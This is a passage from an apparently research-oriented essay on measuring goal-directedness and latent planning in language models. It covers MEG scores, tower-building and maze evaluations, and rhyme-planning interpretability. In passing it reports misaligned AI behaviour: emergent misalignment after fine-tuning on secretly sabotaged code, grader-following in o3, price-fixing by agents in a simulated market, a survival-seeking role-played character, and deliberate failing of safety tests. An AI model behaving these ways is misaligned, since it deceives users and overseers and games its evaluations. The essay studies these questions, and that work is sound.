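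Williams then compares this list with two kinds of representation that researchers have found in language models. Eric Todd and colleagues gave models lists such as "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", which a model continues with "down". They isolated a pattern of internal activity, called a function vector, that represents the task of giving a word's opposite. When they inserted the pattern while a model processed the single word "common", the model wrote "rare". The second kind is the activity that represented "rabbit" before Claude 3.5 Haiku began its line of verse.

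In the simple sense, an internal state has a directive function if it causes a certain kind of output. Some philosophers also require that the state exist because it had this effect in the past, as hearts exist because they pumped blood. Whether a model's state meets this requirement depends on how the model was trained. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text that people have already written, so a state that later steers its writing may be a by-product of that learning. Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes, so it can select a state because it steers that writing. Two models with similar internal states could therefore differ in whether those states meet the requirement.

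Williams finds fairly good evidence for distance in time, abstraction and planning, and the least for commitment. In the poem, for example, Lindsey and colleagues found that "habit" was active alongside "rabbit" before the line began, which resembles considering two options more than having chosen one. Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in some ways but not others, and that saying so may be more informative than a yes or no answer.

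His verdict applies to single representations, and a whole agent may come closer to having a goal. An agent that writes a plan into a file, consults it for hours and changes it only when a step fails shows something like commitment, even if no pattern inside the network lasts for more than a few words.

### The model and the characters it writes

If a conversation does reveal a goal, that goal may belong to the character the text portrays. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus, develops this idea by comparing a network trained to predict text to the laws of physics, and the characters in the text to things those laws govern. The laws of physics have no goals, although some animals governed by them do. Similarly, a network could write both the miser and the saint without sharing the aims of either, if it infers a character's goals from the text as Andreas suggests.

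Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot will say that it has thought of an object, but it may not have chosen one. Suppose it has said that the object isn't alive, fits in a hand and is found in an office. A pen, a mug and a stapler all match these answers. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may answer "pen". If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may answer "mug".

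A person who had thought of a pen would say "pen" every time. Shanahan and colleagues therefore suggest that a chatbot keeps many possible characters open, each consistent with the conversation so far, just as it keeps many objects open. A character's statement that it wants to survive doesn't show that the network wants to survive. They add that a model playing a character desperate to survive can still do real harm if it has tools such as email.

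Setting the temperature to zero would make the chatbot name the same object every time, but this wouldn't show that it had chosen one in advance. A better test is to copy the conversation at one point in the game, then ask "Can you write with it?" in one copy and "Can you drink from it?" in the other. If the chatbot says yes in both, it hadn't settled on an object.

The view fits base models well, since they continue any text in whatever voice it suggests. But developers train assistants to keep to one character, and many assistants now reason in writing before they answer. In a game of twenty questions, such a model can write "pen" in its notes and base every later answer on that, as long as the software keeps the notes. The lack of commitment that language models show when they fail at the game is therefore not permanent.

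There is still evidence that training an assistant works partly by changing the character. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests in the examples explained that the insecure code was for a class. This makes sense if the network learns what sort of character would write the examples, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who helps a teacher isn't.

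The growth of grader-following in o3 is harder to explain this way. Few people in the training text choose their quotation marks to suit an automated grader, so reinforcement learning probably did more than select a familiar character. A defender of the simulator view can say that reinforcement learning created a new character. On the dispositional account, the system still has that character's goals if the same character appears in nearly every conversation and makes nearly every decision. Distinguishing the network from its character remains useful when the character is fragile, for example if an unusual prompt can replace a helpful assistant with a hostile one.

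### Do models have stable preferences?

A stable character should have stable preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for them in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asks whether a model's stated choices fit a consistent utility function, meaning a set of numbers that ranks outcomes by how much the model favours them. They gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose one from each pair. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

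probability of choosing A over B = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula implies that the model chooses A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. If a model usually chose A over B and B over C, but also C over A, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities would fit them well. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were generally more consistent, with cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models they tested.

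This is good evidence that the answers have a structure, but a model can give structured answers without having a goal. For example, it could learn from text to always pick the outcome most people would call better. Its answers would be very consistent, even if it had no tendency to bring those outcomes about.

The most widely reported result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived such exchange rates by fitting curves of the form

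utility of saving N lives = a ln N + b,

where a reflects how much the number of lives matters and b depends on the nationality. Two groups have equal utility when the ratio of their sizes is e^(difference in b / a). If a is 0.1, a difference in b of only 0.23 gives a ratio of ten to one. With the variances used above, that difference means choosing the Japanese life over one American life about 59% of the time. A dramatic exchange rate can therefore come from a slight bias in a model that pays little attention to numbers. Such a bias would still matter, but it would be very different from a settled view that one life is worth ten.

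Researchers disagree about how stable such preferences are when the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked the outcomes similarly across several languages and phrasings. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested leading models with survey questions about cultural values and with other tasks, and found that the models' apparent preferences changed greatly with the format of the question.

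Both findings could be right. A list of 500 varied outcomes includes many easy comparisons, such as one between a small gift and a famine, which keep the overall ranking similar even if closer choices change with the question format. The choices between nationalities are probably among the close ones. Forcing a choice also hides cases where the model has no preference, so a fairer test would allow the answer that two outcomes are equally good.

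On the dispositional account, a preference has to show in what a system does, so a ranking given only in answers to questions is not enough, even if it stays the same however the questions are worded. One could test for such a preference by giving an agent a budget for disaster relief, describing the same emergencies in several ways, and checking whether its spending follows the ranking it gave when asked.

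## Measuring goal pursuit and its distance from the optimum

Suppose the agent with the disaster relief budget follows its stated ranking in eight decisions out of ten. It may have the goal but misjudge some emergencies, have the goal only weakly, or match the ranking by coincidence. Researchers have tried to quantify these possibilities by comparing what a system does with what it would do if it were pursuing a given goal.

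### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) used Dennett's intentional stance to define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if we can predict its behaviour much better by assuming it pursues that goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

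1. Choose the behaviour to explain and a possible goal. Here the behaviour is the direction in which the mouse moves, and the goal is a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. List the policies that a mouse with this goal might follow. A mouse can pursue cheese without being perfect at it, so the list covers every level of success. For each level, it contains the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids any further assumptions about the mouse.
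3. Find the policy on the list that best predicts the mouse's actual moves.
4. Subtract the predictive accuracy of a coin toss.

In this example, the policies on the list have the form

probability of moving towards the cheese = e^k / (e^k + e^(−k)),

where k measures how strongly the mouse favours the higher utility. At k = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as k grows it becomes certain to move towards the cheese. The best match for this mouse is k = ln 2, which makes the probability 0.8. The score is then

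MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The part in brackets is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. Predicting the mouse's moves by tossing a coin gives an average loss of 0.69 nats, and assuming that the mouse pursues cheese reduces it to 0.50.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because k can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They mention that one could negate the score of any policy that does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

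Scores are also hard to compare between tasks because they add up over decisions. A mouse that made ten such choices perfectly would score 6.9. That is more evidence of a goal than a single choice provides, but it doesn't mean that the mouse wants the cheese ten times as much.

### What the score depends on

If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. They need to restrict which functions they try, because any system that behaves predictably perfectly matches a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. A language model at a temperature of zero would get the maximum score for the goal of writing whatever it writes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest measuring goals that concern outcomes beyond the system's own actions. For a coding agent, such a goal could be making the tests pass rather than typing particular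 characters.

They tried the score on simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The more random moves they mixed into an agent's policy, the lower its score. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target area, an agent with an optimal policy scored lower for the goal of reaching that area, since many careless policies would also have got there. But it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the few target squares nearest to it. The agent therefore scored higher for a goal the experimenters hadn't set than for the one it was optimally pursuing.

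The score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. In CoinRun, for example, the goal of reaching the coin would have predicted the agent's moves very well in the training levels, but not in the later ones.

MEG also does not separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate step as for the target. For example, someone who works only to buy a house, and whose work affects the purchase only through their savings, will score at least as highly for saving as for buying the house. This lets researchers find signs of a long-term goal without waiting years for the outcome.

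A bigger weakness for judging language models is that MEG doesn't distinguish lack of ability from lack of motivation. A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse with an excellent sense of smell but little appetite might both find the cheese 80% of the time, and both would then score 0.19.

### Did the model do its best?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each model with what it could have achieved, instead of with a perfect player. Their formula is

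goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of ability − random return),

where the return is the total reward for a task. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Here is an example with invented tower heights. A model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 18 cm. Given how accurately the model can measure blocks, its towers would average 17 cm if it did its best, but they actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is

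(16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Measured against the perfect tower, the model would score only (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5. Its towers are 1.5 cm short of the optimum, 1 cm because its ability is limited and 0.5 cm because it didn't use all the ability it has.

The difficult part is finding out what a model could achieve. Everitt and colleagues estimated this from simpler tasks. Their blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In one simple task, the model had to report the height of a single block after measuring it as often as it liked. The researchers recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size about every block, chose the two that seemed tallest and stacked them. They used the average height over 10,000 simulated towers to estimate the return the model would get if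 it fully used its ability.

They used the same approach for three other tasks. In the first, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while random actions replaced a fifth of its own and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave the tasks to three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

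Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The shortfall was clearest in measuring, where every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were over 10 cm, which is more than the height of any block in the game. More measurements would have helped, since the average of nine readings is typically a third as far off as a single reading.

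Taking fewer measurements isn't always a mistake. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, measured the two tallest three more times each, and built the tallest possible tower. It didn't need to know the exact heights of the other two. But most models that took fewer measurements built worse towers than their abilities allowed.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only modestly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its performance on the simple task predicted.

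### Is the missing part effort?

Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as an unwillingness to use an ability. To test whether the models instead lose track in long conversations, they took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task by themselves, so the length of the text wasn't the main problem.

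However, an experimenter who takes a model through a task step by step also decides what the model should do next and when it should move on. Keeping up the quality of one part of a job while planning the rest may be a separate ability. If so, the missing 0.5 cm in the invented example could reflect a limit that the simple tasks don't test. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always had the right general plan, but a model can have the right plan and still carry it out badly.

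The models may also have had other aims, such as keeping their answers short. Developers often train models to do this, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it could conflict with careful measurement. The optimum also depends on what measuring costs. Their instructions put no limit or price on measurements, so the best policy was to continue until another reading could hardly change the choice of blocks. If the user had to pay for every reading, stopping early might have been optimal.

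The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a general trait. The researchers also had models build a tower that fell partway through, and checked whether they tried again. The models' tendency to rebuild followed roughly the same order, except among the Gemini models, which is a large exception because they were three of the eight models.

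All eight models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The findings are therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models.

### A reasoning model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a target square in grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. It received the whole grid as text, including the walls, and chose one step at a time. Since nothing was hidden, a standard search algorithm could find the shortest routes and thus the optimal steps.

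The model took optimal steps 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Every step was optimal in grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. These differences grow over a route. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97.3% accuracy would take ten optimal steps in a row 76% of the time, compared with 9% for a model with 78.7% accuracy. The model also did worse when it was further from the target, mainly on the larger grids.

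This pattern suggests limited ability more than a failure to pursue the target, because a model that wasn't pursuing it would be unlikely to do so well in easy grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. So the model wasn't just moving in one direction out of habit, as the CoinRun agent may have been. But the researchers also limited its reasoning effort to "low", because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning on the hardest grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

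Unneeded keys sometimes distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps went towards the key. When there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, compared with about 50% if the key had no effect on its choice.

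Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent needs a key to open a door. A prompt that didn't mention keys would help separate the two explanations. The key rarely kept the model from the target, which it reached in 98.9% of runs without a door. The model behaved much like Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent, although that agent had learned the habit from rewards in the game.

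The researchers also tried hiding squares until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B then walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model since replaced by newer ones, also returned to known dead ends. Both models' written reasoning focused on the current position and almost never mentioned earlier moves. The researchers didn't pursue these informal trials because they couldn't tell failures of ability from failures of goal pursuit. Hidden squares also change the optimum. An agent can't be faulted for walking towards a wall it hasn't seen, so a fair comparison requires the best policy for an agent with the same information.

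### Judging a model by its own map

Even when the whole grid is visible, a model may take a wrong step that would make sense if its mistaken internal map of the maze were correct. Arghal and colleagues therefore looked for such a map in GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded the network's activity just before it began to reason, and trained a probe to predict what was on each square from this activity. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the target were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. A simpler, linear probe got only 39% of squares right on 11 × 11 grids, so either the map was hard to read from the network's activity or the first probe had partly constructed it.

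The researchers then calculated which steps would have been optimal on the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the support for it. There are only four directions, and two of them are often equally good, so a wrong step will often fit an inaccurate map by chance. On grids of every size, the model's steps also matched the real maze at least as well as they matched the decoded map, which suggests that the model had information the probe missed. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that contain random errors would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

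After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, but the model's next step became easier to predict. A second probe identified the next step from the network's activity 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more steps, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, although the probe got all of the first five steps right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the network from representing the maze to choosing the next step. The model could also reread its written reasoning by then, so it may have relied less on its internal activity to keep track of the maze.

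None of this shows that the model used the decoded map. To test whether it did, the researchers replaced some of the network's activity with its activity on another grid, where the agent or the target was elsewhere and the right step was different. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's choice in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer always did, but that is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid as input. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where changing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

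Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with a different model and task. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write programs with two to four listed sub-tasks, such as checking whether any words are palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose output represented the next sub-task. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier text into the current computation. When they copied this output from a program in one programming language into a program in another, the model usually began the first program's sub-task, written correctly for the second language. The output therefore influenced which sub-task the model began without determining the exact text.

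A transformer can pass a state directly from one token to the next only a limited number of times, because each transfer uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and does what remains. If so, looking for a single stored goal may be the wrong test, because the network could reconstruct the goal whenever it needs it. But the prompt specified the sub-tasks and their order, so the experiment shows more about how a model follows an assigned goal than how it forms one. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models of this size didn't reliably keep to a sub-task when something unexpected interrupted it.

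### Missing cheese, narrower goals and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a researcher's model fits a system. Several of their objections use variations of an example about a mouse and cheese.

If there is no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for obtaining it. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that moving at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. This objection doesn't refute MEG, because when no move affects the utility, the list of policies contains only random movement, so assuming the goal doesn't improve the predictions and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible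 score in this maze, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, since a score of zero means only that the behaviour is no evidence of the goal.

The same answer works for their example of a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and for a stone that can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that Everitt and colleagues' measure could in theory handle both cases, because it takes ability into account. Strictly, its formula gives zero divided by zero in such cases, so there is no score. This is reasonable, because a task on which no policy beats random behaviour can't be used to test how hard anyone is trying.

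The measure still has a limitation in the empty maze. A mouse that has searched that maze for an hour may want cheese very much, but its score for cheese is zero. Testing whether the mouse wants cheese would require a maze where its choices affect whether it gets any.

The objection about coarse and fine goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. If the mouse has only encountered one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can tell any two of them apart by finding a situation where they lead to different choices, such as offering the mouse a carrot. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, so MEG can compare the goals on a list but can't show that the list contains the right one.

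Everitt and colleagues' measure partly avoids this problem because the experimenter states the goal in the prompt. The score then shows how well the model used its abilities for that goal, but gives little information about other goals it might have been pursuing. The problem returns when the instructions are vague, because a model told to build a tall tower might reasonably stop at one that is tall enough.

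In another example, two mice race for the same cheese, and each one's choice depends on the other's. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the standard method behind MEG doesn't allow. Running the race in stages removes part of this difficulty, since each mouse can respond only to what the other has already done. An experimenter can also fix the second mouse's policy and treat it as part of the first one's surroundings. The resulting score is meaningful, but it applies only to that opponent. If both mice are learning to outwit each other, moving away from the cheese could be a bluff or a mistake, and deciding which requires assumptions about what each mouse expects the other to do. The objection therefore applies wherever several agents adapt to each other, as in the simulated market where Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices.

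Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network helps. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise. However, the classifier compared the raw weights of separately trained networks, which can do the same task with very different weights. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked at the activity of a single network, where a pattern can keep the same meaning from one task to the next.

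Part of the disagreement is over the word "objective". A MEG score depends on the choice of goal, behaviour and surroundings, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say it measures the evidence a set of variables provides. But two researchers who agree on these choices should get the same number, much as people can measure speed objectively once they agree what it is relative to. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such a number can't settle which goal a system really has.

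### Why an agent falls short

An agent that falls short of the optimum may lack ability or effort, have a different goal, or have no goal. A single low score isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, because each could produce the same result, such as a short tower or a wrong turn.

If an agent falls short because it lacks ability, it should also do badly on the separate parts of the task, and better tools should help. If it falls short because it lacks effort, it should do well on the parts, and might improve with encouragement or a larger reasoning budget. But a larger budget can also make the agent more capable, so improving with one doesn't prove that the agent was holding back.

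If the agent has a different goal, its mistakes should lead towards that goal. GPT-OSS-20B's detours went mostly towards the key, so removing the key would test whether the model was pursuing it. An agent without a relevant goal should behave in much the same way when the objective changes. A model that was trying to build a tall tower, however, should choose different blocks when the prompt asks for a short one, even if it measures the blocks badly in both cases.

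Repeating a task can show whether an agent goes wrong in a consistent way. Statisticians divide the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a prompt asks for a 15 cm tower. One agent builds a 13 cm tower every time, so its bias is −2, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 4. Another builds 13 cm towers half the time and 17 cm towers the other half, so its bias is 0, its variance is 4 and its average squared error is also 4. The first agent might be aiming for 13 cm, while the second doesn't seem to be aiming consistently for any wrong height.

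*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies a similar division to language models' answers to exam questions. When frontier models had larger reasoning budgets, a smaller share of their error came from inconsistency (variance). Bias and variance were both larger on questions that took models longer to reason about, presumably because those questions were harder. Bias doesn't prove that a model has a different goal, nor does variance prove that it has none, because faulty measurement can cause both. A builder aiming for a set height would make every tower too short with a ruler that reads 2 cm too high, and noisy measurements could make the towers' heights inconsistent.

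An agent may also do badly on purpose. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system could fail a safety test because failing serves some other aim. Everitt and colleagues' formula would not detect this if the agent held back equally on the simple tasks and the full one. In the invented example, a model that deliberately measured badly throughout might appear able to build only 16.5 cm towers, and it would then get a perfect score of 1 for building them.

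## Planning ahead inside the network

Pursuing a goal often requires preparing several steps ahead. A language model may seem unable to do this because it outputs one token at a time. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) argues that next-token training forces a model to commit at every step without exploring several continuations, and that the model uses as much computation on easy tokens as on hard ones.

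However, the way a model outputs text doesn't determine what it works out before each token. Suppose that writers continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The correct probability for "an" as the next token is then

P(an) = P(an accountant) + P(an auditor) = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

The probability of a next token is a sum over all the texts that could follow it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that there are far too many texts to add up, so a language model learns to estimate the sum directly. In this example, a model that ignored the later words and gave "an" a probability of 0.25, because "a" is much more common, would have an average loss of 1.17 nats. A model that gave "an" a probability of 0.8 would have an average loss of 0.50 nats. Next-token training therefore rewards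 a model for taking later words into account.

*Thinking into the Future* also reports that networks got better at mazes and Sudoku when trained to predict several steps ahead internally before choosing a token. Ordinary training may therefore leave models worse at planning than they could be, but this result doesn't show that they can't plan at all.

### Two conditions for latent planning

A model could also get "an" right by having learned that "financial records is" often comes before "an", without representing any profession. To separate such habits from planning, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning as planning in a network's internal activity, without writing the plan out. It requires a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

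1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

A representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it makes the model write "accountant" and also makes it write "an" first. A representation of Austin in "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably meets only one. A model may form it as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But it probably has no effect on "is", which a model can predict without knowing any capitals.

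Some earlier studies of planning only checked whether a probe could predict later words from a network's activity. This isn't enough to show planning, because later words can be predictable without it. If a model is counting by twos (0, 2, 4, 6), a probe that uses only the current number can predict the number three steps later.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), by Wu, Morris and Levine, calls such clues "breadcrumbs", meaning information that helps with the current token and also happens to help predict later ones. The alternative is pre-caching, where a model computes something now because it will be useful later. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's Gemma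 2. Features the model had learned for later tokens helped predict those tokens less than features it had learned for the next token did. But these results don't rule out latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. A representation of "accountant" that helps a model choose "an" is useful immediately, so a search for pre-caching could miss it.

Hanna and Ameisen also showed that a probe can find information that has little effect on the output. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a story that had led to a different animal. The models produced the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't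 change. Presumably the models could still use the story's first sentence to generate an animal later, because the researchers hadn't changed that sentence. The words before the animal weren't tailored to it either. For example, one model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, a description that would fit many other animals.

### Changing a network's activity

Replacing activity in this way is called activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the activity at a chosen token from the second run into the first, in one layer or in every layer, and check whether the first run's output changes. If it moves towards the second prompt's output, the copied activity contained something the model uses.

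Steering adds a pattern to a model's activity instead of replacing that activity. For example, to make a poem rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", researchers can average the model's activity separately over many lines that rhyme with each word, subtract the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and add the difference to the model's activity.

Feature circuits give a more detailed picture but take more work. A network's individual units often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the first. The transcoder has many more units, but only a few are active at once. These units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept, such as accounting. A program then traces how strongly the active features raise or lower each other's activity. Because the transcoder is an imperfect imitation, the resulting diagram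 is only a hypothesis, which researchers test by turning features up or down in the original network. Lindsey and colleagues say this approach gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Such interventions gave early evidence of planning in a chess network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's usual search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't.

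Leela's network keeps separate activity for each square of the board. In these puzzles, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. When Jenner and colleagues patched the activity for the square where the player's second move would land, the network became much less likely to choose the right first move. On average, the effect would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect. A probe could also identify the player's second move 92% of the time.

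*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later found signs that the network looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and considers more than one line of play. This is closer to what a learned optimiser would do. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a network's learned preferences can override what it finds by looking ahead.

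### An accountant and one dog

Hanna and Ameisen tested latent planning in language models with Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two groups separately. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion weights wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

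The small models made mistakes even when they could work out the answer. In another task, the models had to complete sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Small models wrote things like "are 1 dog", with the right number but a verb that didn't match it.

Feature circuits suggested how the larger models succeed. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they increased the activity of other features that promote "an". When the researchers switched off the "accountant" features, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied such features by five where a model had wrongly preferred "a", "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Boosting random features didn't help. The interventions hardly affected cases that called for "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

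The "accountant" features seem to work largely through features that promote "an", rather than pushing the model towards "an" directly because the two words often appear together. When Hanna and Ameisen turned the "accountant" features up while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, and so not need to plan the article, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the number still influenced the verb.

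These results are good evidence of both kinds of planning, but only for planning one word ahead. They also depend on the task. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

A rhyming couplet requires planning over a longer distance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet about a carrot, which rhymed "grab it" with "like a starving rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so the "rabbit" features met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. In the circuit, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which promoted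 the word "like".

The researchers could also choose the last word themselves. In a poem about moonlight, they activated a feature for "green" at the line break, and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They tried "green" and "rabbit" in 25 random poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model can write towards a word it represents, but not how often it chooses such a word without intervention.

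In the carrot poem, steering changed the final word only when the researchers applied it at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls this the study's sharpest evidence for planning. If the model had chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, steering should have worked there instead.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word between that token and the planned word, and removed the planned word. No features passed this test. Nainani and colleagues call the model's behavior improvisation, because features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where clues from sound and meaning seemed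 to combine.

Yet the same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which is item 1 in Python. Features for this "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduced the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. So whether a model plans depends on the task as well as the model.

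### Looking for the rhyme in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used ten groups of rhyming words and 105 first lines for each. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated

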